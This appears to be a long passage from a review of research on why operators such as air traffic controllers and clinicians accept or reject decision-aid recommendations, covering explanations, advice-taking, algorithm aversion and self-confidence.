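Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill tested whether people want contrastive answers when a system surprises them. In their first experiment, *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, 181 people saw a program sort texts into categories, with an explanation of each choice. Factual explanations gave the reasons for the category the program had chosen, while counterfactual ones gave the reasons for choosing that category instead of another. If the theory is right, factual explanations should suit expected outputs and counterfactual ones unexpected outputs.

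Riveiro and Thill found that factual explanations worked when the output matched the user's expectations, but neither factual nor counterfactual explanations were adequate when it did not. The counterfactual explanations showed signs of containing some of what people needed. Riveiro and Thill concluded that knowing what the user expected is not enough to produce a good explanation of a surprising output.

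One possible reason is that the surprising outputs were mistakes. Riveiro (2024) states the two hypotheses in terms of correct and incorrect predictions in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, a set of slides that covers the experiment. If a program files a football report under politics, reasons for choosing politics over sport are reasons for a wrong answer, and it would be odd to find them satisfying. The controller's advisory was surprising but sound, so there was a good reason to give for it. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about explanations of errors than about contrastive explanation in general.

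A second study, Riveiro and Thill's *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), described various outputs of a text classifier and asked people what explanation they would want for each. One group chose from a list and another answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. When it did not, people who chose from the list disagreed, while the 55 who wrote their own answers leaned slightly towards a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system works inside.

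This is good evidence for the first part of the theory, that surprise creates the demand for explanation. It supports the second part less well, because people who ask how the system works are asking about the machine in general, and may want to find out whether it is broken, rather than why it chose one category over another. Riveiro speculates that people might need to learn the basic mechanism before they can use counterfactual explanations. If so, an experienced operator who already knows how the aid works might ask the contrastive question that these participants did not.

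The participants were also judging labels on texts, with no plan of their own to defend and no consequences for accepting a bad answer. Their stated preferences depended on how the researchers asked, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on such preferences.

### Clinicians who want reasons and agreement

Recent interviews in intensive care come closer to real decisions. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a small group of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. In the second part of the study, participants worked through a real patient's record. At four, seven and ten hours into treatment, they said what they would do, saw the program's recommendation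 and said whether they would change their minds.

The program's recommendations differed greatly from what the patient's own clinicians had done. At seven hours, it recommended about a third of their vasopressor dose and nearly twice as much fluid. The patient's blood pressure was by then well above the usual target, and a senior nurse could not understand why the program would continue even a small dose of vasopressor. This is an example of opacity, and the nurse's question is contrastive because it asks why the program recommended a small dose rather than none.

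Two other nurses objected to the fluids. One worried about overloading a patient who was passing little urine, and the other preferred to keep the vasopressor and cut the fluids. Neither seems to have been confused about what the fluids were for. A rationale for the extra fluid might have changed their minds, but it would have had to answer their objections as well as supply missing information.

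Participants said they would need a clear rationale for the program's results and that they preferred suggestions that agreed with their own views. A first-year doctor would follow the program on a night shift only if its advice was sensible and matched the doctor's own judgement. A doctor who applies that rule will follow the program only when it doesn't change the treatment.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found the same combination among seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. Participants saw a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each alert came with two sets of reasons, produced by different methods, which did not fully agree. All the alerts were correct. Participants valued explanations, especially for complex cases. They thought that junior staff would need them most,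 and that senior staff would look at them mainly when the output differed from what they expected, much as the theory of surprise suggests.

But 12 of the 14 linked their trust to how well the tool fitted their own understanding of the patient, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. The conflicting reasons did not trouble them much as long as the alert was right. One doctor preferred one set of reasons because it fitted what the doctor already believed. By that standard, an explanation makes sense when it fits what the listener already believes, so people who ask for a better explanation are partly asking for one that agrees with them.

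Another doctor wanted to know what had made the tool "perform in such a different way to what I was thinking". Rahman and colleagues list this remark as evidence that clinicians trust a tool more when it fits their own thinking, which would support the mismatch account. But the remark is also a contrastive question, so it could equally support the opacity account. The doctor may have been put off by the difference or may only have wanted to understand it.

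None of these interviews shows what clinicians would do in practice. The Australian participants had never used an AI tool of this kind at work, and the London participants were treating a hypothetical patient. People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. Alam found that physicians relied on spoken or written reasons when they explained diagnoses, yet written reasons did not make users of the simulated system more satisfied. People cannot reliably report whether they have understood an explanation, either. Mueller and colleagues point to the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something complicated, and warn that more explanation may raise trust without raising understanding.

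### Separating opacity from mismatch

The case that can distinguish the two accounts is an operator who fully understands the recommendation but has a different plan. The Shannon replays could not distinguish them by comparing familiar solutions with unfamiliar ones. Recommendations that match the operator's plan cannot do so either, because both accounts predict acceptance.

To test the opacity account, researchers could repeat the Shannon experiment and give a random half of the controllers an explanation with each advisory. Before deciding whether to accept an advisory, every controller would predict which aircraft would cross first and how far apart the two would pass. These predictions would show whether the explanation had worked, whereas simply asking controllers if they understood would not. If explanations that worked closed the gap in acceptance between controllers' own solutions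 and their colleagues', then opacity caused the gap. If the gap stayed the same, the mismatch account would be the better one.

The wording of the explanation would matter. "B crosses first, 5.5 miles" only describes what the advisory will do, whereas "slowing A adds no distance, and turning it adds three miles" gives a reason to change the plan. If only the second explanation persuaded controllers, they had understood the advisory all along but lacked a reason to prefer it. Supporters of the opacity account could say that the question "why not my turn?" had gone unanswered, while supporters of the mismatch account could say that the controllers preferred their own plan until they heard a good argument against it. No experiment would separate these two descriptions of the same event.

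A different test would show controllers a baffling advisory before they have noticed the conflict, so that they have no plan for it to contradict, although it might still go against their habits. If controllers often refused these advisories, but rarely did once a line of text gave the predicted distance, the refusals would be hard to explain by anything but opacity.

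## The inference account: disagreement counts as evidence against the system

According to the inference account, operators reject a recommendation that differs from their own options because they believe they are usually right and infer that the system is probably wrong. This judgement about accuracy can be sound, and operators can make it even when they understand the recommendation and feel no attachment to their own plan.

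### When an operator should yield

Suppose a physician picks the right diagnosis from five possibilities 80 percent of the time, and exactly one of the five is right. A decision aid also names one of the five. The physician and the aid err independently, and when either is wrong, each of the four wrong diagnoses is equally likely. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 patients if the aid were right 90 percent of the time and if it were right 60 percent of the time.

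| Outcome | 90 percent aid | 60 percent aid |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 725 | 500 |
| They disagree and the physician is right | 80 | 320 |
| They disagree and the aid is right | 180 | 120 |
| They disagree and both are wrong | 15 | 60 |

In the first column, the physician is right about 800 patients, and the aid is wrong about a tenth of those, which gives 80 disagreements. Of the 200 patients the physician gets wrong, the aid is right about 180, which gives 180 more. Both are wrong about the other 20, but they choose the same wrong diagnosis for a quarter of them, which leaves 15 disagreements.

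A physician who knows that the aid is right 90 percent of the time should defer to it when the two disagree. Among the 275 patients they disagree about, the aid is right about 65 percent of the time and the physician about 29 percent.

But a physician with a new aid may not know how good it is. Suppose it is equally likely to be the 90 percent aid or the 60 percent one. Adding the two columns gives 775 disagreements among 2,000 patients, and only 275 of them involve the 90 percent aid. A single disagreement therefore lowers the chance that the physician has the better aid from 50 percent to 35 percent. The physician is right in 52 percent of these disagreements and the aid in 39 percent, so the best policy is to reject the aid's diagnosis, even though this means rejecting some correct diagnoses from a very good aid.

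A simpler argument gives the same answer. When the physician and the aid agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the disagreements. Whichever is more accurate overall is therefore right more often when they disagree. An aid that is equally likely to be 90 or 60 percent accurate has an expected accuracy of 75 percent, which is below the physician's 80.

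The disagreement also gives the physician a reason to expect less accuracy from the aid next time, whereas an agreement would be a reason to expect more. After two agreements in a row, the chance that the physician has the good aid rises to 68 percent, and the aid's expected accuracy rises to just over 80 percent. If they then disagree about a third patient, the physician should accept the aid's recommendation, but only by a narrow margin. A physician new to the aid can therefore be right to reject a recommendation that someone with a little experience of it should accept.

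The effect of a disagreement also depends on how certain the physician is about the particular patient. If they are 99 percent sure of their diagnosis, one disagreement lowers the chance that they have the good aid from 50 percent to 21 percent. If they are guessing at random, the chance stays at 50 percent, because either aid would match a random guess one time in five.

The model assumes that only one answer is right. When several would work, as in most conflicts between aircraft, two competent people can easily choose differently, so disagreement is much weaker evidence of error. The researchers had told the Shannon controllers that every advisory would resolve the conflict, so inferring error from disagreement probably explains little of the controllers' resistance to their colleagues' solutions. The controllers could still have inferred that an unfamiliar solution was worse.

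### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists have measured how much people let advice change their minds. In a typical experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

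Someone who first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 45 has moved 5 of the 20 units toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice came from other students' estimates. In a sample question about the opening of the Suez Canal, the first estimate was 1905 and the advice was 1830. The midpoint is 1867.5, and the canal opened in 1869.

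Most participants stayed much closer to their own answers than that. The average weight of advice was 0.27, which would have moved the Suez estimate only to about 1885. Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so there was little reason to favour either.

Underweighting the advice did the participants little harm. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice, and giving it more weight would have reduced the error only slightly further. Most of the benefit came from moving their estimates toward the advice at all. An operator who can only accept or refuse a recommendation cannot move partway, so underweighting advice may hurt an operator more than it hurt these students.

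The more accurate half of the participants gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. This fits the inference account, since people who are right more often have more reason to keep their own answers. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the evidence for their own opinion but cannot see the evidence behind the adviser's. This resembles the opacity account, but it applies even when the advice is easy to understand. For example, an estimate of 1830 is clear but comes with no reasons, whereas a person who answered 1905 remembers having reasons for that date.

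Yaniv's advisers were people, but Yaniv also cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants discounted a statistical forecast, giving their own forecasts about twice as much weight.

### Advice that is far from the first estimate

If people knew exactly how accurate an adviser was, the distance between the advice and their own estimate would often be irrelevant to how much weight the advice deserved. When errors are normally distributed, the best weight is the same at any distance. Distance matters when people are unsure how accurate the adviser is, because a large gap suggests that either they or the adviser made a serious mistake.

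Yaniv tested this with 48 people, who received advice that differed from their first estimates by an average of 24, 50 or 94 years. The more knowledgeable half gave the advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17 as the distance increased. The less knowledgeable half gave it weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear decline. The inference account predicts this difference, because only someone who knows the subject has good reason to think the adviser is the one who is wrong. But in a third study, where a computer produced advice by adding years to each person's estimate or subtracting them, the weight declined with distance in both groups.

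When there are several opinions, people can see which one differs from the rest. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey, in *Combining advice*, found that people discount an extreme opinion in a small set that they see only once. An operator with a single decision aid has only two answers, their own and the aid's, and must decide which one is the outlier.

Yaniv's three distance categories were too broad to show what happens when advice is very close to a person's own estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, used 15 levels of distance between estimate and advice. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated how far apart European capitals are and received advice that differed from their own estimates by 5 to 75 percent. The students believed the advice came from someone who had ranked seventh out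 of 100.

The weight of advice was low when the advice was very close to participants' own estimates, rose steeply as the gap widened, and then declined slowly. When the advice was 5 percent away, participants kept their original estimate about 80 percent of the time. They also became more confident in their answers, which suggests that they took the advice as confirmation rather than rejecting the adviser. A second experiment on the calorie content of food showed the same pattern, as did a later study, *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*.

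More distant advice also moved people's estimates further in absolute terms, even though they gave it less weight. For example, if someone first estimates 1,000 kilometres, they move 80 kilometres when they give a weight of 0.4 to advice of 1,200, but 210 kilometres when they give a weight of 0.3 to advice of 1,700. People therefore discount surprising advice without dismissing it, and an operator may refuse a recommendation that has partly persuaded them.

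### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Operators often don't find out whether a recommendation was right, so they need another way to judge the system. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) proposed that people use agreement with their own answers, weighted by their confidence in those answers. Disagreement therefore lowers their opinion of an adviser more when they are sure of their answer than when they are unsure.

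For a choice between two options, with independent errors, the rate of agreement is:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here *a* is the person's accuracy and *b* is the adviser's. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. A person who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with an 80 percent adviser 62 percent of the time and with a 60 percent adviser 54 percent of the time. The agreement rate ranks the two advisers correctly but understates the accuracy of both. Even a perfect adviser would agree with this person only 70 percent of the time, so someone who only counts agreements can never discover that an adviser is better than they are. Weighting agreements by the person's confidence solves this, because a very good adviser will agree mostly when the person is sure.

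Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea by briefly showing 46 people two boxes of dots and asking which contained more. Four virtual advisers then gave their opinions. Two were right 80 percent of the time and two 60 percent. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and half got no feedback on individual answers. In both groups, the more accurate advisers had more influence on people's answers. People can therefore learn something about an adviser's quality without feedback on individual answers.

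This inference works only if the adviser's errors are independent of the person's. In a second experiment with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right only 60 percent of the time but agreed with participants 80 percent of the time, and slightly more often when the participants were wrong. Agreement from this adviser should have made people less confident. Participants without feedback still gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, whether or not those advisers were accurate. Their answers showed some sensitivity to accuracy, but agreement had the larger effect.

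Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found the same problem with machine advice. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed dating would want to see their dates again. The first 20 questions were ones people tend to feel confident about. Each person worked with one of three models, which were all right on 14 of the 20 but were designed to match most people's answers on 40, 70 or 100 percent of them. The next ten questions were ones people tend to be unsure about, and all three models gave the same answers to them.

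People followed the model more on those ten questions if it had agreed with them more before, whether its answers were right or wrong. Yet the model that had agreed least was right on all six of the earlier questions that most people got wrong, while the model that had agreed completely gave the majority's wrong answer on all six.

Participants also rated the models that agreed with them more as more understandable, although none of the models gave explanations. This complicates the opacity account, because operators who say they cannot follow a system may partly mean that it disagrees with them.

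In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 questions that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 percent of them. The stated accuracy then affected how much people relied on the model, and earlier agreement no longer increased their reliance. This is some of the best evidence for the inference account over the mismatch account. If people simply preferred systems that think as they do, learning the model's accuracy should not have removed that preference. However, the participants were not experts with an established way of working. Pescetelli and Yeung also found that people put more trust in advisers who tended to agree with them, even when they received feedback on every answer. People may find it easier to use a single accuracy figure than to keep track of how accurate four advisers are.

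In a third experiment, disagreement on a question participants felt sure about reduced their reliance on the model only when it had agreed with them on other questions they felt sure about. When the agreements were on questions they were unsure of, the disagreement made no significant difference. Lu and Yin had expected it to reduce reliance in both cases.

People who are right only half the time on a two-option question can't judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, because the formula then gives 50 percent agreement with every adviser, however good or bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used difficult questions of this kind about physics, probability, logic and facts. In a preliminary test, students got 47 percent right. In the main experiments, participants discussed five questions with an AI chatbot.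 For the first four, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, for the wrong answer every time, or for each half the time.

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the consistently helpful chatbot persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and Jones and colleagues found no advantage for the helpful chatbot. These participants did not reject the system just because it disagreed with them. This is consistent with the inference account, which applies much better to experienced operators, since people who know little about a subject have little basis for thinking that the other party is wrong.

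### Two sound reasons to overrule a good system

An operator may also have information that the system lacks. In the earlier case where the aid had the wrong speed for B, a controller who had just heard the pilot report the correct speed would be right to reject the advisory, whatever the aid's overall accuracy. An aid might be right 90 percent of the time overall but only half the time when its data are out of date. A controller who knows that the data are out of date, and is right 80 percent of the time, should compare that 80 percent with the aid's 50 percent.

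But the system may also have information that the operator lacks, such as the position of a third aircraft. Operators notice when they have extra information, but they cannot easily notice when the system does. Yaniv described the same imbalance between one's own reasons and an adviser's. A specific fact, such as a pilot's report, is therefore a much better reason to refuse a recommendation than a general sense of knowing the traffic.

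The other reason is that the system may weigh possible mistakes differently than the operator does. In *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*, Sebok and Wickens (2017) distinguish systems that diagnose a situation from those that recommend an action. A diagnosis eventually proves right or wrong, but a recommendation made under uncertainty also depends on how bad the possible mistakes would be, and a physician's weighting of those mistakes may differ from the system's.

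For example, a physician and a decision aid might both estimate a 10 percent chance that a patient has cancer. The odds are nine to one against, so a biopsy is worthwhile only if missing a cancer would be more than nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. If the aid's designers treated a missed cancer as 20 times as bad, the aid will recommend the biopsy. A physician who thinks it is five times as bad, perhaps because this patient is frail and the procedure is risky, will decline.

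Neither the physician nor the aid has made an error about the cancer, so improving the aid's diagnoses would not end the disagreement. But the physician might well see the disagreement as an error by the aid. Sebok and Wickens argue that operators will therefore tend to regard systems that recommend actions as less reliable. If so, the physician will wrongly conclude from a difference over values that the aid is less accurate, and may then distrust its diagnoses too. Sebok and Wickens did not test this argument in an experiment.

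### Overconfidence

This reasoning depends on operators knowing how accurate they are. Suppose the physician is right 80 percent of the time but believes the figure is 95, and knows that the aid is right 90 percent of the time. When they disagree, the physician will give their own diagnosis a 66 percent chance of being right and the aid's 31 percent. The true figures are 29 and 65 percent. The reasoning is valid, but it leads the physician to overrule the aid in exactly the cases where the aid would have improved their results.

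Experience does not necessarily correct this. Suppose the physician has the 90 percent aid, but starts out unsure whether it is that one or the 60 percent one and never learns the true diagnoses. Over 200 patients, the physician and the aid would typically disagree 55 times. A physician who knew their own accuracy would be more than 98 percent sure after 40 patients that the aid was the good one, and almost certain after 200.

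The overconfident physician expects about 29 disagreements from the good aid and 85 from the poor one. After seeing 55, they would conclude that the aid had only a 13 percent chance of being the good one. With more patients, they would become even more certain of the wrong answer, because they blame the aid for disagreements that their own errors caused.

People have some sense of their limits. Yaniv's less knowledgeable participants rightly gave advice more weight, although the group as a whole gave it too little. But correcting people's views of themselves may not be enough. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that a tutorial designed to do this made no significant overall difference to how much people relied on an AI system or how well they performed. Those who had overestimated themselves improved somewhat, but the change did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance,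 and those who had underestimated themselves did worse.

### Outcomes, and the ones operators never see

Feedback on outcomes is a more direct remedy. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) tracked how feedback changed trust from one decision to the next. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, they then tried to choose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid.

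The aid's failures reduced trust more than its successes raised it. This asymmetry can be sound reasoning. If an operator is unsure whether an aid is right 90 or 60 percent of the time, each success multiplies the odds in favor of 90 percent by 1.5, and each failure divides them by four, so it takes between three and four successes to offset one failure.

Other changes in trust are harder to justify. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the participant's final answer was also wrong, although the aid's mistake was the same either way. When the aid was right, trust rose more if the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. This larger rise could be reasonable if participants took their own mistake as a sign that the question was hard. It also suggests operators would learn most from seeing that a recommendation they disagreed with was right.

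Operators who refuse recommendations often miss this evidence. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker who supervises a machine, such as a physician deciding whether to perform biopsies. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the physician agrees, the result shows whether the machine was right. If the physician declines, there is no result, and the physician's opinion of the machine stays the same.

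They showed that a physician working with a machine may never find out which of them is better. In some conditions the physician hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. The physician may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better, so the trap does not always lead to too much refusal. This can happen without any dislike of machines, because the decisions themselves determine what the physician sees. The model shows that a careful person could fall into this trap, but it does not show how often real physicians do.

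If operators count each disagreement against the system, as the inference account proposes, their opinion of it falls every time they refuse a recommendation, and they never see a result that could correct that opinion. A controller who rejects a recommendation to slow aircraft A and turns it instead sees it pass the other aircraft safely, and may take this as proof that refusing was right. The safe pass shows that the turn worked, but the controller never finds out whether slowing A would have worked too.

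## The source account: distrust of machines and confidence in oneself

According to the source account, the controller refuses to slow aircraft A because the suggestion came from a machine, or because the controller trusts their own judgement more than anyone else's. If a respected colleague had proposed the same speed change, the controller might have tried it.

Westin summarises research in which operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the task themselves, and use the automation when their trust is greater. Refusal can therefore come from low trust or from high self-confidence. A better track record might raise an operator's trust in the aid, but it would do little to persuade someone who feels certain of their own plan. In either case, the operator may decide to refuse before reading the aid's recommendation.

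### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and tested one possible cause, that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They predicted how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before seeing any of the next ten forecasts, each participant chose whether all ten of their own or all ten of the model's would determine a bonus. The bonus paid a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

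Beforehand, one group of participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out, another saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The model missed by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on their own forecasts.

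The same thing happened in two online studies, in which 410 and 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Human errors in that task were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts had seen the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

This design separates the source from the content unusually well. Participants had not seen the forecasts they were choosing between, so they could not have objected to a particular one. Those who had seen only the model's practice forecasts had made none of their own, so past disagreements with the model could not have affected their choice either.

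The larger online study suggests that people noticed both the model's errors and their own, but lost confidence mainly in the model. With no experience of the task, participants expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. The model actually ranked 6 perfectly, and participants ranked 2. Experience roughly halved both expectations, to 15 for people who saw the model's results and 8 for people who saw their own. But confidence in the model fell from 3.75 to 3.34 on a five-point scale, while people's confidence in themselves hardly changed, from 2.92 to 2.78.

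Some apparent aversion to algorithms is self-confidence. In another study, Dietvorst and colleagues made the bonus easier to win for some participants by paying for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the actual result. These participants chose the model less often than the others did. They were about as confident in the model, but more confident in themselves. People also seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, although this comparison is between separate studies.

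The preference may have other explanations. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which suggests that people like human forecasts because they vary more and so offer a better chance of an exceptionally good one. This fits the 2015 results poorly, since participants in every group thought the model more likely than a person to get a forecast exactly right. Control may matter too. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, which would be surprising if they objected simply to machines.

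Operators rarely face the choice that these participants faced. A controller can judge each advisory separately instead of handing over the next ten conflicts. Westin cites a study by Wickens and colleagues in which a conflict-warning aid gave false alarms 45 percent of the time, and controllers went on using it much as before. They anticipated conflicts themselves and checked the alerts against the raw data. People who can check an aid's output may have less reason to abandon it after a mistake.

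### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They gave people identical advice and told some that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates. In three experiments, people gave more weight to the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it:

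| What people estimated | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in next week's chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one person would like another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

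The two sets of findings are compatible. Participants in Logg's experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's results also tended to prefer it or were indifferent. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms, sometimes an unrealistically good one, and lower it when they see one make mistakes. An operator who has worked with a decision aid for a month will have seen it fail, so Dietvorst's experiments match that operator's situation more closely than Logg's do.

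But the preference for algorithms also weakens when people can rely on themselves. In a further experiment, 403 people did the airline-passenger task. Before making their own estimates, they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88 percent of those whose alternative was another participant's estimate, but by 66 percent of those whose alternative was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people rated their own estimates above a stranger's. Self-confidence, or a wish to do the task themselves, was enough to make a third of people choose their own estimate over the algorithm's.

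Even people who prefer an algorithm may give it too little weight. In another of Logg's experiments, one group received a single person's estimate and another received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's. The first group gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24, and the second gave the algorithm's 0.34. The best weights would have been about 0.5 and nearly 1, so participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person but fell further short of the best weight for it. Comparing only the two labels would not have revealed this shortfall.

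### Experts

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and the probability of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then revised their answers after receiving advice.

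The public gave the algorithm's advice more weight than human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they were not especially hostile to machines, but discounting the advice made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the public was more accurate than the professionals with the algorithm's advice.

This result best matches the case of experienced operators who reject decision aids, but the two groups differed in much more than expertise. The professionals were older on average, for example, and all but three were men. Three forecasts are also too few to show how much the professionals would lose by ignoring advice over a career.

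### The same advisories under two labels

Westin's experiment on the source of advice comes closest to the controller's situation. The five experienced Swedish controllers who had solved the right-angle conflict by hand later received advisories for it in two sessions. Westin told them that an air traffic controller had made all the advisories in one session and automation had made all those in the other. A label in the window where they accepted or rejected each advisory showed its stated source. Each session included one matched and one mismatched advisory.

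The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. The one they rejected had the automation label and matched the solution of the controller who rejected it. Agreement ratings, response times and answers to a standard trust questionnaire, which the controllers filled in for each source, also differed little between the labels.

In a second questionnaire, they compared the two sources directly by marking a point on a line between them. Their answers leaned slightly towards the human. On average they thought the human's advisories were safer and would rather work with the human again, although two of the five gave neutral answers throughout. They favoured the human most strongly when judging which source had solved the conflict more as they would have, even though the solutions were the same. An operator who says that a machine "doesn't think like me" may therefore be reacting partly to being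 told that the source is a machine.

Five controllers are too few to show much. Even if controllers would refuse a quarter of all automated advisories, a sample of ten would contain one refusal or none about 24 percent of the time. These controllers also had few reasons to refuse. Westin had told them that every advisory would solve the conflict, and two of them said they had accepted advisories they did not agree with. Each advisory appeared 20 seconds into the scenario, but when working by hand, the controllers had first acted after 53 seconds on average, so many probably did not yet have a plan of their own to be confident in.

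### Thinking one knows the task

Professionals like those Logg studied have both skill and confidence. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) measured the two separately in an online experiment with 529 people. Participants played a game in which three diners repeatedly eat together, each ordering a hot dog or a lobster, and split the bill equally. In any single round, a diner does better by ordering lobster, but all three do better if they all order hot dogs than if they all order lobster. The other two diners were programs that tended to copy the participant's last order but differed in how likely they were to betray or forgive, so participants had to work out the programs' habits to choose well.

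An on-screen assistant called the Dining Guru calculated which dish would earn more, and participants could see its recommendation by moving the mouse over it. Schaffer and colleagues varied three features of the assistant:

- whether it explained its recommendation with a bar chart of the points each dish was likely to earn
- whether it worked automatically or required participants to enter their own estimates of the other diners' behaviour
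- how much error the researchers had added to its calculations

Before the game, participants rated how familiar they were with games of this kind. After some training, they took an 11-question test of how well they understood this game.

People who claimed more familiarity with the game followed the Dining Guru less, scored lower on the test and made slightly fewer good choices. Test scores had no direct effect on whether people followed the advice, so the people who ignored it were those who believed they knew the game, whether or not they did. Most would have gained by following it. Participants made the best choice in 59 percent of rounds. The accurate version of the assistant would have done so in 78 percent, and even the least accurate version would have matched their 59 percent.

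Oddly, people who claimed more familiarity also said they trusted the assistant more. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these people were being polite, or that they thought the assistant's advice was good but their own judgement better. Some people may also simply agree with most statements on a questionnaire, including "I am familiar with this" and "I trusted it". That would make the link between claimed familiarity and trust an artefact of the questionnaire, but it would not explain the link between claimed familiarity and ignoring the advice.

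Among the quarter of participants who claimed least familiarity, explanations raised the share of rounds in which participants followed the advice from about 30 to 40 percent. Explanations made no significant difference to how often the others followed it, including the most self-assured quarter. In that quarter, people who saw explanations were worse at judging how the other diners were behaving, possibly because they had too much to take in.

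One reason may be that self-assured people seldom looked at the advice. Participants followed it in only 33 percent of rounds on average. Someone who looked at every recommendation but chose at random would have matched it half the time, so many participants must often have played without looking. Schaffer and colleagues confirm that people who claimed more familiarity consulted the assistant less. Better reasons for a recommendation are unlikely to help when people don't look at it, which is a different problem from rejecting it after reading it. The participants were playing an unfamiliar game for small stakes, so the results may not apply to people who have done a job for 20 years and are right to think they know it.

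The effect of errors supports Dietvorst's account. Participants followed a less accurate assistant less often when they had to enter the estimates themselves, but not when the assistant worked automatically, because the automatic version made its errors hard to notice.

### Separating the source from the content

Later research has not found a consistent preference for either source. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes findings that range from aversion to appreciation. It cites a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as much as professional salespeople, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. Disclosure changed customers' behaviour, but people deciding whether to buy something may object to dealing with a machine without doubting its advice.

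The label seems to matter less when people revise a judgement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines data from a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which participants stated a belief, received advice labelled as human or AI, and then stated their belief again. The advice itself was the same, and participants revised their beliefs by similar amounts under both labels.

Labels have clearer effects on ratings. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, participants trusted comments labeled as human more than comments labeled as AI. People who knew AI well and used it often were still susceptible. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) varied the label and the advice independently. People rated AI-written advice nearly half a standard deviation better when it carried an expert's label than when it had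 no label. Content mattered about as much. When AI-written and expert-written advice both carried the AI label, people found the expert's more readable and less misleading by similar margins. The experiment measured opinions of the advice, not whether anyone would act on it.
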